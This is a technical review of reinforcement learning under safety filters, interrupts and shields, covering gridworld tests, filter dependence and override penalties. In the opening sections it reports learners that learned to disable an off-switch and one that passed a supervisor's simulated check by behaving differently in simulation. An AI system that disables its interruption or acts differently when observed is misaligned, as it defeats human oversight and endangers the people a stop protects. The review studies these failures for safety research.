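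In an extreme test that illustrates the last point, three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the layer favoured whichever actions the policy gave a low probability. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the action worth 1, and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to propose mostly the action worth −1, and averaged 0.55.

REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, averaged −0.54, although proposing all three actions equally often would have earned 0. Langlois and Everitt left the analysis of its behaviour to future work, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. This is a large gap for robotics because PPO, which trained the walking policies of *SENTINEL* and the Go2, is also a policy-gradient algorithm.

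### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known tests of these predictions. In its off-switch world, a robot has to cross a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. Its path goes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer walk.

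A robot that leaves the button alone averages less than −25, because half its episodes end at −100. Pressing the button gives a clearly higher average reward. Leike and colleagues still count pressing it as a failure, because the interruption represents a safety stop that protects warehouse workers, and the reward doesn't account for their safety.

Of the two deep-learning algorithms tested, A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. A2C's result is the closest evidence here for how PPO might respond, though it comes from a single toy world and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of their training runs.

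In the whisky world, the robot heads for a gold coin worth 50 points, and a flask of whisky worth 5 points is in its path. If the robot drinks the whisky, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's target learned to walk around it.

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with simpler algorithms, which store a separate value for each state instead of using a neural network. They made the whisky grid smaller and biased the drunken moves away from the goal.

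| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action, as if nothing could block it | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Not at all; it compares total returns | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both worlds, because the interruption and the drunkenness both replace the policy's action with another, and each algorithm treats that replacement the same way in both. Q-learning values the interruption cell as if the robot could always walk on, so pressing the button would gain it nothing. It also values the position after the whisky as if the robot could then walk straight to the gold, so the whisky appears to add five points with no drawback. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies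 account for the reward lost to the replacement, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the switch.

In another test, the supervisor judged the policy by simulating it. Only evolution strategies found a policy that passed by behaving differently in simulation.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to on-policy versus off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. The difference depends instead on whether the learning target includes the replacement action.

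The whisky example is also a fair model of some reflex layers. If a walking robot's gait overheats a motor, its torque will later be reduced, and its designers would like the policy to account for that in advance. They would not want it to do the same for an emergency stop. An algorithm that ignores every override is therefore no more suitable for a real robot than one that responds to all of them.

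### Which action goes into the record

Designers can often choose between the two behaviours without changing the algorithm, by recording either the proposed or the executed action after an override. Suppose the cart proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and its filter brakes at 2 m/s². If the record contains the braking command, the learner gets accurate information about braking and none about accelerating, and an algorithm like Q-learning learns as if the layer did not exist. If the record contains the proposal, the learner finds that proposing acceleration near a wall slows the cart, so it learns about the layer as part of its environment, like friction.

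To get good behaviour from Rainbow in the off-switch world, Leike and colleagues had to alter their program so that it learned from the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that in the whisky world, recording the proposed action would teach Q-learning to avoid the flask. A designer could get the desired behaviour in both worlds from one algorithm by recording executed actions for the off switch and proposed actions for the whisky. This works only if the override depends solely on the state and the proposed action. A layer that inspects the whole policy can't be treated as part of the environment.

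Recording the executed action does not completely hide the layer from the learner. Some algorithms use the rewards from several consecutive steps in each target, and those rewards reflect any overrides along the way. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so Leike and colleagues restricted it to one-step targets. And if a hardwired layer blocks an action every time, the record never contains that action. Its estimated value stays at the initial guess, or at whatever a neural network extrapolates from other actions, and the policy may keep proposing the action only because of that estimate.

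PPO adds a difficulty because its update compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose the sampled action. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses a third option. Its policy steers a simulated drone through traffic, and a supervisor sometimes takes over temporarily. During a takeover, the method records the action the policy proposed but does not use the outcome to make that action more or less likely. Those steps still train the network that estimates future returns and the policy's memory of what it has observed.

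That removed the false credit, but with a standard policy, interruptions still raised the risk of collision after the drone regained control. During a takeover, the policy's memory fills with observations from the supervisor's manoeuvres. Conrad and colleagues then gave the policy its own previous proposal and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. The best of their three designs had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy. For a policy with memory, including information about overrides in its input can therefore be safer than leaving it out.

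### Training under a perfect filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, take the opposite approach to hiding the layer. They record the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead out of the largest safe set and changes no other action. It has three parts:

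1. Training that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the policy proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of a standard kind also converges with the filter in place.
3. A policy whose return under the filter is within ε of the best possible is, when deployed with the same filter, also within ε of the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

So in the long run, a learner that trains under a perfect filter achieves at least as much return as one that solves the safety problem directly.

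The proof compares two equations for the best achievable return V(s). In the filtered world, with φ(s, a) as the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a,

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · (average V of the next state) ]

In the original world, with a controller that may use only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · (average V of the next state) ]

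A perfect filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The executed actions available in the first equation are then exactly the safe actions, so the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1, applying the equation repeatedly shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions towards zero, so there is only one solution. The best filtered return must therefore equal the best safe return.

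For example, when the cart is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, its safe accelerations for the next 0.1 s run from −2 to 0 m/s². A minimal-change filter replaces any higher proposal with 0, so the policy can still use the whole safe range. A switch that replaces unsafe proposals with full braking leaves the same range available, because the policy can still propose coasting itself. The choice of substitute may change how quickly the algorithm learns, but not the best return it can reach.

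The theorem's guarantee applies to the policy and filter together. Under the minimal-change filter, proposals of 0, +1 and +2 all have the same result, so an optimal policy may propose any of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover the policy once someone removes the filter, which is the problem of dependence.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two simulated driving tasks. One filter simulated a recovery before accepting an action, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. The filtered methods' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the task of circling quickly inside a walled area, the policy trained with the recovery filter did significantly better than the rest. The theorem doesn't predict this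 advantage, which probably arose because the filter kept the learner from spending its training time on crashes.

Zhang and colleagues provide a sharper test, using a system with two position limits that is simple enough for the exact safe set to be known. The reward is never positive, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.37 | 100% |
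| Trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Trained through an over-strict filter | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Trained through a lax filter | −187.46 | 0% |

Learning with the exact filter barely reduced the return, as the theorem predicts. With the team's own learned filter, the policy reached a return of −220.64 with no violations, but when they left that filter out of the policy's training, the return fell to −230.45 and 2.5% of episodes had violations. On a second benchmark, the same change cut the return by more than half.

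### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption about the largest safe set is the hardest to meet. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard method for computing that set exactly doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and their own driving tasks had 40 and 72 observed quantities. Designers of larger systems use a smaller safe set or an estimate. A smaller set excludes some safe actions that the best policy may need, as the over-strict filter in the table shows.

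The filter must also give the same response to the same state and proposed action throughout training and deployment. A thermal current limit meets this condition only if the state includes temperature. If an engineer adjusts a threshold between training and deployment, the best policy under the old threshold may not be the best under the new one. Small changes may do little harm. Zhang and colleagues' filter kept changing while the policy learned, yet a new policy trained with the finished filter achieved nearly the same return, −221.09.

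It is easy to start every episode in a safe state in a simulator, but harder to guarantee this outside one. In Zhang and colleagues' simple system, no actions could have maintained safety from 350 of the sampled starting states. When they pushed a simulated humanoid at the start of each episode, the best method kept it out of protected areas in only 85% of episodes. The theorem doesn't cover what a filter should do, or what a policy will learn, once no safe action is left.

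Oh and colleagues don't list protection from tampering as a separate assumption, but their definition of a perfect filter implies it. A perfect filter corrects unsafe proposals in every state of the safe set. If pressing a button turned the filter off, it would correct nothing in some of those states and so would not be perfect. The theorem therefore excludes the option of disabling the filter, which the off-switch world was built to test.

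Finally, the result applies only to algorithms that converge, and only after they have converged. It does not estimate how long convergence takes, and there is no proof that PPO with a large neural network converges to the best policy.

### Why both results can be true

The off switch stops the robot half the time, whether or not a worker is in the way, and the robot can disable it by pressing a button. A reward-maximising learner gains from pressing the button because the switch blocks many harmless crossings. A perfect filter would instead stop the robot only when a crossing could end in a collision, and it would have no button within the robot's reach.

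Langlois and Everitt's analysis implies that evolution strategies and other reward maximisers still take a perfect filter into account. They still have an incentive to steer towards states with fewer overrides, but this does no damage because the filter is equally strict throughout the safe set, so they simply choose the most rewarding safe route. Their incentive to shape actions so that the filter lets them through is also harmless, because it leads them to propose safe actions.

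Real filters make errors that a learner can respond to. If a filter blocks harmless actions, the policy can gain by avoiding the region where they are blocked or, if it has the means, by disabling the filter. If a filter is too permissive, the policy may reach rewards that no safe policy could. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the lax filter allowed a return of −187, higher than the best safe controller's −219, so training favoured the behaviour that broke the limits. Experiments are needed to show how often learners find such gaps in practice.

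Hiding the layer from the learner removes the incentive to disable it, but *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal. A cart that learns as if it had no filter may keep driving at a wall because of a reward on the other side, and never turn towards a smaller reward it could reach.

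## Do policies come to depend on the layer?

The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers only the policy and filter together, so a policy that is optimal behind a perfect filter can still crash without it. In several experiments, policies lost much of their safety or success without the layer. But a policy trained without a layer can be just as weak if its reward is incomplete, so the size of the drop doesn't show what caused it.

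### The on/off test

The basic test is to freeze a trained policy and run it on the same task with and without the layer. The difference in results measures how much the policy depends on the layer.

A large difference doesn't prove that training behind the filter caused the weakness. A policy that had never met a filter might also crash if its reward took no account of collisions. Finding the cause takes a second policy, one that trained without the layer. If "unaided" means running without the layer, the two quantities are:

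- dependence = success with the layer − unaided success, both for the policy that trained with the layer
- cost of training with the layer = unaided success of the policy that trained without it − unaided success of the policy that trained with it

### 880 agents and four filters

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran this test on 880 agents. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, all in simulation. Half used PPO and half used SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm that favours exploration. The filters were a backup switch and a minimal-change filter, each with an explicit or an implicit safe set, although the pendulum had only the implicit switch. There were five ways of training:

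1. without a layer
2. without a layer, but with a penalty for breaking a limit
3. with the layer and no penalty
4. with the layer and a penalty for each override
5. with the layer, recording the executed action in place of the proposed one

The researchers trained each combination with ten random seeds, numbers that determine the chance events in training. Each trained agent then attempted its task 100 times with the layer and 100 times without it.

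In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and succeeds if it comes within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The layer enforces a speed limit that tightens as the distance d shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205·d

At 100 m, the spacecraft may move at about 0.41 m/s.

PPO agents trained for 2D docking behind the implicit switch, with no penalty on overrides, docked in 92% of episodes with the layer and 34% without it. On the pendulum task, agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with or without the layer. In 3D docking, agents trained with a penalty on overrides succeeded in 89% of episodes with the layer and 92% without it. By the end of training, the pendulum and 3D docking policies had almost stopped triggering the layer, so removing it changed little.

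The filter design also mattered. These are the success rates of the PPO agents in 2D docking:

| Filter during training | No penalty: with layer → without | Penalty on overrides: with layer → without |
|---|---|---|
| Backup switch, explicit set | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Backup switch, implicit set | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Minimal-change filter, explicit set | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 |
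| Minimal-change filter, implicit set | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit switch. They suggest that a switch lets the agent gather more varied experience because it intervenes only at the last moment, while a minimal-change filter steers the agent away from the boundary earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because the implicit switch also intervenes late and its agents lost far more.

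Success rates can also hide dependence. Agents trained with the explicit switch but without a penalty docked almost as often without the layer, but they broke a speed limit in an average of 155 of the 230 steps per episode. They had come to depend on the layer for safety, though not for docking. For agents trained with the penalty, the average fell to about one step in 703.

### Was the layer to blame?

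In the same experiments, PPO agents that trained for 2D docking with neither a layer nor a penalty for speeding docked unaided in 27% of episodes, and in 73% when the researchers added the implicit switch afterwards. They looked almost as dependent on the layer as agents that had trained with one. Agents that trained with the penalty but no layer docked unaided in 93% of episodes. This comparison points to the reward as the cause, because the weak agents all trained with a reward that ignored the speed limit.

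Chance makes small differences hard to interpret. The study includes four groups of PPO agents that trained for 2D docking with neither layer nor penalty, one as a baseline for each filter. Their success rates without a filter ranged from 20% to 47%, a much wider spread than the gap between 27% and 34%.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed determines whether an agent becomes dependent on the layer, citing the wider spread of results without it. For success rates, however, any yes-or-no outcome with a 34% average would produce exactly the reported spread, so the spread can't show whether a third of the agents docked reliably or every agent docked a third of the time.

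Their finding that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC is also weak. No group of SAC agents docked in more than 6% of 2D episodes, even with the layer, so removing it could not lower their success rate much. The researchers note that the reward had been tuned for PPO. The SAC agents were also dependent when measured by speeding. After training behind the implicit switch without a penalty, they broke a speed limit in 357 of 576 steps once the switch was removed.

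Recording the executed action made PPO's results worse. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the layer, which overrode them about 28 times per episode, but only 65 steps without it. In 2D docking, they almost never succeeded with or without the layer.

A filter can also be so strict that removing it helps. In 3D docking, the implicit minimal-change filter intervened at almost every step. Agents trained without the filter, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 80% of episodes with the filter off and 3% with it on.

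### When the layer hides a lesson

Two other experiments give clearer evidence that training behind a layer can itself do harm. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), a learner plays a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, a shield blocks any corridor where the risk of a collision is too high.

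One set of agents had a reward that encouraged risky attacks, with 100 points for a win and −100 for a loss. After training, each played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with it.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Looser shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

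Training behind the shield led to 172 fewer wins when the agent later played alone, and the penalty recovered less than half of them. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty applies too early. It discourages a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is punished right after the move that causes the crash. The paper gives one result per setting, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

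The second experiment involves no trial and error. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, trained a simulated drone to fly through mazes by imitating an expert controller. With the filter in training, the network minimised

‖executed − expert‖² + 0.1·‖proposed − expert‖²

If the network proposes an unsafe action and the filter changes it to exactly what the expert did, the first term is zero. Only the second term, which has a tenth of the weight, still corrects the proposal.

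With the full set of training examples, the policy trained with the filter reached its goal in 96 of 108 flights with the filter on and 72 with it bypassed. A policy that never had a filter reached the goal in 102. With smaller training sets, the policy that never had a filter again did better than the filter-trained policy with its filter bypassed. Bypassing the filter hurt progress more than safety. The drones that failed usually ran out of time, and only six of the 324 flights with the filter bypassed hit a wall, all at the same bend and with the same training seed.

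The three studies fit together once the cost of training with the layer is separated from dependence:

| Experiment | Trained and run with layer | Trained with layer, run without | Trained and run without layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, implicit switch, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Snake, no penalty | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Drone maze, full training set | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

In all three tasks, the policy trained with a layer came to depend on it. When both policies ran without the layer, the one trained without it did clearly better only in Snake and the maze. In those two tasks, training without the layer taught the policy what it needed, through lost games in Snake and the expert's example in the maze, and adding the layer weakened that learning. In docking, training without the layer didn't teach the policy the speed limit either, so there was no such learning for the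 layer to weaken.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a much more severe case. Three simulated robots had to cross a space with four obstacles. After training with SAC behind a minimal-change filter, they collided in 98.3% of episodes when run without the filter. The reward included a collision penalty, but the learner never received the penalty because the filter prevented every collision during training.

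Action aliasing adds to the problem, because the learner can overvalue a dangerous proposal that the filter turned into a harmless action. The filter also keeps robots away from near-collisions, so the policy gets no training in escaping them. With an algorithm that learns only from executed actions, collisions fell to 8% of episodes. But with 16 robots, policies from both algorithms collided in every episode, because crowding led to close encounters that training had not included.

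### Taking the layer away after training

If dependence comes from missing experience, giving the policy that experience before removing the layer should reduce the dependence. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six grid worlds where the learner can't see the full state. They wanted to remove the shield because it can be too cautious and because a policy without one is easier to analyse formally. They kept the shield active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually towards zero.

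| Shield | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, almost half of the remaining training episodes included a violation, which is strong evidence of dependence. Fading the shield out worked far better. During fading, an unsafe choice occasionally went through and received a bad reward, while the shield still blocked most of the others.

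Even after the sudden switch-off, agents had half as many violations as those that never had a shield, the opposite of the Snake result. The tasks and the procedure both help explain this. Rewards were rare in these grid worlds, and an unshielded beginner often crashed before finding one. In the obstacle world, random moves led to a crash after about 12 steps, while a shielded beginner survived and reached the goal after about 47. Unlike the Snake agents, these agents also kept learning for 4,000 episodes after the switch-off, so Carr and colleagues measured how well a dependent policy recovers.

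Fading out a shield permits some violations during training. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid them by copying the filter's behaviour into the policy, a method known as distillation:

1. The robots train behind the filter, and the policy learns from the executed actions.
2. A program generates artificial states in which robots are close to an obstacle or each other and moving closer.
3. The filter corrects the command that a simple goal-seeking controller would give in each state.
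4. The policy learns to propose the corrected command itself.

The robots don't have to enter the dangerous states. In the three-robot task, collisions without the filter fell to zero for both learning algorithms. The robots also became more cautious, and the share that reached their goals fell from about 100% to between 93% and 95%. With 16 robots, 7% to 13% of episodes still had a collision.

For robots that can set their velocity directly, the method also gives a mathematical bound on how far they can enter the safety margin. The barrier condition is dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, where h is the remaining distance beyond the margin. If the unaided policy misses this condition by at most ν at every step, h never falls below −ν/α, so small errors don't build up over time. With α = 2 per second and a 5 cm margin, the policy could approach an obstacle up to 10 cm/s faster than the filter would allow without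 touching it. For robots that control acceleration instead, such as the drones in the flight tests, the bound can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on measurements.

### Evidence from real robots

Gadipudi and colleagues flew their distilled policies on three to five Crazyflie drones, with no filter at any point. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes a humanoid that climbs stairs without a filter after training with both a filter and safety rewards. The paper warns that training with a filter alone may never teach the policy the constraint. Adding the rewards may not be enough for harder tasks. When Gadipudi's group tested the same combination on teams of three simulated robots that control acceleration, the robots collided in 23% to 67% of episodes.

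*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports hardware tests of learned policies with a safety filter on and off. The policies succeeded about 80% of the time either way. The filter slows the robot down along its intended path instead of pushing it off course, so it changes the task less than most filters do. But the policies learned from recorded demonstrations, so the tests don't show whether reinforcement learning behind a filter creates dependence.

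These hardware studies confirm that a policy can work without a filter after suitable training. None of them turned the filter off on a robot whose policy had trained behind it with no countermeasure against dependence. The simulated results suggest that the robot could easily crash in such a test, but the size of the effect on real machines has not been measured.

### Relying on the layer deliberately

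Some designers want the policy to use the layer's protection. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses both an action and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer gaps between updates save computation and communication, but the system runs uncorrected in the meantime. A layer predicts the state at the end of the gap. If the prediction crosses a threshold, a simple backup controller takes over and the next update comes after the shortest permitted time.

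In simulation, the average gap for a pendulum was about 0.4 s, against 0.2 s for a standard method that calculates a safe gap at each update. On a flat model of a quadrotor, the learned gaps were 3.5 times as long as the standard ones. Policies that trained and ran without the layer chose shorter gaps:

| System | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
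| Cart with a balanced pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Flat quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

These are different policies, so the table shows what training with the layer made possible, not what would happen if someone switched the layer off. Switching it off might change very little under normal conditions, because the best policy for the cart and pole triggered the layer in only 0.04% of its decisions.

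When Haroon and colleagues reduced the masses in the cart-and-pole system by 30% without retraining, the layer intervened in 14% of decisions. Every episode still ended safely, though the average gap fell to 0.2 s. An on/off test under the original conditions could therefore have shown almost no dependence in a policy that needed the layer once the system changed.

### Does it matter if the layer always stays on?

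Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, accept that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but say this is "not a problem if the safety filter is used during evaluation". On this view, the policy and the filter need to work well together, and a policy trained without the filter can work badly with it. On a real Crazyflie, a PPO policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter began to correct it, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

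The drone maze shows how such a mismatch can arise. With the smallest training set, adding the filter only after training cut arrivals from 90 to 60 of 108 flights. The policy trained with the filter arrived in 102. In one flight, the filter reduced the acceleration to zero at a bend and the drone stopped. Its sensor readings then stopped changing, so the policy kept proposing the same action and the filter kept correcting it in the same way. But with more training examples, adding the filter after training did no harm.

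Other methods train the policy to work with a particular filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adapts a finished humanoid policy to a filter already in use.

The argument that dependence is harmless holds only if the layer is permanent. That is a safe assumption for a torque limit set by what the motor can physically deliver, but a software filter can lose a sensor, run out of time or find no solution. Gadipudi's group found that the time for one correction grew from 0.3 ms with three robots to 16.9 ms with twenty, which is a third of the time available for each control step. Their filter also needs the position and proposed action of every robot, so it stops working if communication fails.

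A policy that depends on the layer also needs the layer to be correct. An error in the filter's model may do no damage if the policy would stay safe by itself, but a dependent policy can't be relied on to do so, and frequent overrides give the error more chances to cause harm. In the docking experiment, the unpenalised agents behind the implicit switch triggered it in 137 of 483 steps. Even with the full training set, the maze filter corrected about two fifths of the drone's proposed actions.

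Finally, anyone who reuses the policy elsewhere has to check it again. A company might move it to a robot with a different filter, relax a threshold that proved too cautious, or use the network as the starting point for another product. Each change removes part of the layer that the policy trained with.

Whether the dependence is acceptable also depends on what training with the layer achieves. On a physical robot, it can prevent crashes during learning, which may justify the dependence. In a simulator, crashes do no damage, so the benefit has to come from faster learning or better final performance. Zhang and colleagues argue that training through the filter lets a policy adapt to its interventions. In Snake, this brought almost no benefit. With the shield on, the agent trained without it won 913 games and the agent trained with it won 906. Training without the shield and adding it afterwards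 would have given the same protection and a policy that could still play well if the shield failed.

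## Why do policies keep pushing against the layer, and what stops them?

A policy that trains behind a filter often keeps proposing actions that the filter has already corrected thousands of times. One reason is that many different unsafe proposals lead to the same result after filtering, so the policy gets no signal about which are further from safety. Another is that the reward may be highest beyond the safety limit. Penalizing overrides can reduce these proposals, but too large a penalty makes the policy avoid the limit even when the best safe action is right beside it.

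### Many proposals, one result

When the example cart is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, a minimal-change filter turns every proposed acceleration between 0 and +2 m/s² into 0. These proposals all earn the same reward, a problem called action aliasing.

Aliasing doesn't reduce the return if coasting is the best safe action, because a proposal of +2 then has the best possible result. But if braking at 1 m/s² would earn more, small adjustments don't reveal this to a policy that proposes +1.5, because it earns the same return at +1.4 or +1.6.

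Random exploration can give the policy information about actions inside the limit. Many algorithms sample each action from a bell curve around the policy's preferred one. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about one proposal in 44 is a braking command when the preferred action is +1, but only about one in 740 is when the preferred action is +1.5. The policy therefore learns less about actions inside the limit the further it drifts past it.

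### The filter as environment or as part of the policy

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared two ways of training through a minimal-change filter. In both, the filter maps a proposal u in state x to

Φ(x, u) = the action ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

where s is at most zero for safe actions. For the cart in its present state, Φ(x, u) is the smaller of u and 0.

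The first way, used by Oh and colleagues, treats the filter as part of the environment. The algorithm trains a critic, a second network that estimates the return q(x, u) from proposing u in state x, and then moves the policy in the direction that increases q. The critic has to learn the filter's effect from data. If it learns this perfectly, q is flat across all proposals that lead to the same executed action, so the policy gets no gradient among those proposals.

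The second way makes the filter the last layer of the policy network. The critic now rates only executed actions, and the algorithm uses the chain rule to work out how the network's parameters θ affect them:

∇θ(executed action) = ∇uΦ(x, u) · ∇θπ(x)

The factor ∇uΦ measures how much the executed action changes when the proposed action changes. For the cart, it is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so an unsafe proposal produces no update. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem. With several action dimensions, the gradient disappears only in the blocked direction. A drone pressing against a virtual wall can still learn to move differently along the wall, but not to press less. In a corner between two walls, it can't learn to do either.

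Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same for both versions. With A2C, whose critic rates states rather than actions, the two versions also make identical updates at every step if they start from the same point. The proof does not cover PPO, although PPO's critic also rates states.

The two ways differ for algorithms such as TD3, an off-policy method whose policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 in simulation to balance a pendulum, hold a flat quadrotor in place, steer a point robot around obstacles, and run a building's battery and heat pump. They tried several remedies, each at four strengths. The table gives average returns (closer to zero is better) with each remedy at its best strength.

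| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with distance loss | Same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. This is probably because a real critic's errors always leave some gradient for the policy to follow, whereas the zero in ∇uΦ is exact. Even so, the quadrotor policy trained with the filter in the environment triggered about 194 overrides per episode.

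With a remedy, the filter-in-policy version matched or beat the other version on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to train because each update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem. The returns varied widely between episodes, and choosing the best of four strengths inflates every remedy's results, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

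### Chattering

On a physical machine, pushing against the filter can show up as chattering, the rapid alternation between the controller's commands and the filter's corrections.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues produced chattering on a Crazyflie drone using a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback formula that involves no learning. The drone's target path swung 1.5 m to either side, but the filter allowed only 0.75 m. So a controller that takes no account of the filter can cause chattering even if it doesn't learn. Chattering also appeared in a simulation where the filter's model was almost exact.

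A measure of how sharply the commands changed over a flight was 2.6 without a filter and 30.3 with a standard predictive filter. Such rapid changes can weaken the safety guarantee, because engineers estimate the filter's model and its error bound from recorded motion. If the recordings contain no such fast reversals, the real error may exceed the bound.

Their remedy was the filter that minimises later corrections as well as the next one. When it did this over ten steps, the score fell to 6.2 and the largest correction fell from 0.46 to 0.30 m. But the filter corrected 194 of 497 commands instead of 76, because it intervened earlier. The flight was much smoother even with more overrides, which is another reason not to judge a controller by its override count.

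In simulation, the ten-step filter took about 60% longer to compute than the standard one. It doesn't suit a human operator, because it has to simulate what the controller will propose next. Penalising every change of command is simpler, but the drone still had a score of 15.9 with this method, and in simulation it altered fast movements that were safe.

### Charging for overrides

A longer horizon makes the filter gentler but leaves the policy as it was. To change the policy, designers most often subtract something from the reward at each override. They can charge a fixed amount or an amount that grows with the correction:

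new reward = reward − α·‖proposed − executed‖²

The cart shows the difference, with a fixed penalty of 1 and α = 1:

| Proposed | Executed | Fixed penalty | Proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 m/s² | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| +1 m/s² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 m/s² | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The fixed penalty makes unsafe proposals score worse than safe ones, but it is the same for all of them, so a policy that proposes +2 still gets no benefit from proposing +1 instead. The proportional penalty shrinks as proposals get closer to the limit, which gives the policy a gradient back towards it.

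Fixed penalties are also hard to tune. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) tested them on a simulated robot that has to reach the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per override did not change how often the shield acted. At 0.1, the policy learned to avoid the shield no matter how much its performance on the task suffered.

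Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the proportional penalty with PPO on a drone flying figure eights that extended slightly past the permitted area. They changed training so that the filter corrected the actions, the reward included the penalty, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They compared the resulting policies with ones trained without a filter. All the policies in the table flew with the filter on. The highest possible return was 250 in simulation and 375 on the real drone.

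| Training | Return, simulated | Command changes, simulated | Return, real | Command changes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 16.4 | 264 | 237 |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per violation | 199 | 3.2 | 312 | 144 |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 213 | 9.4 | 314 | 235 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214 | 7.5 | 316 | 200 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 211 | 3.8 | 306 | 154 |
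| All three changes, α = 100 | 202 | 3.0 | not flown | not flown |

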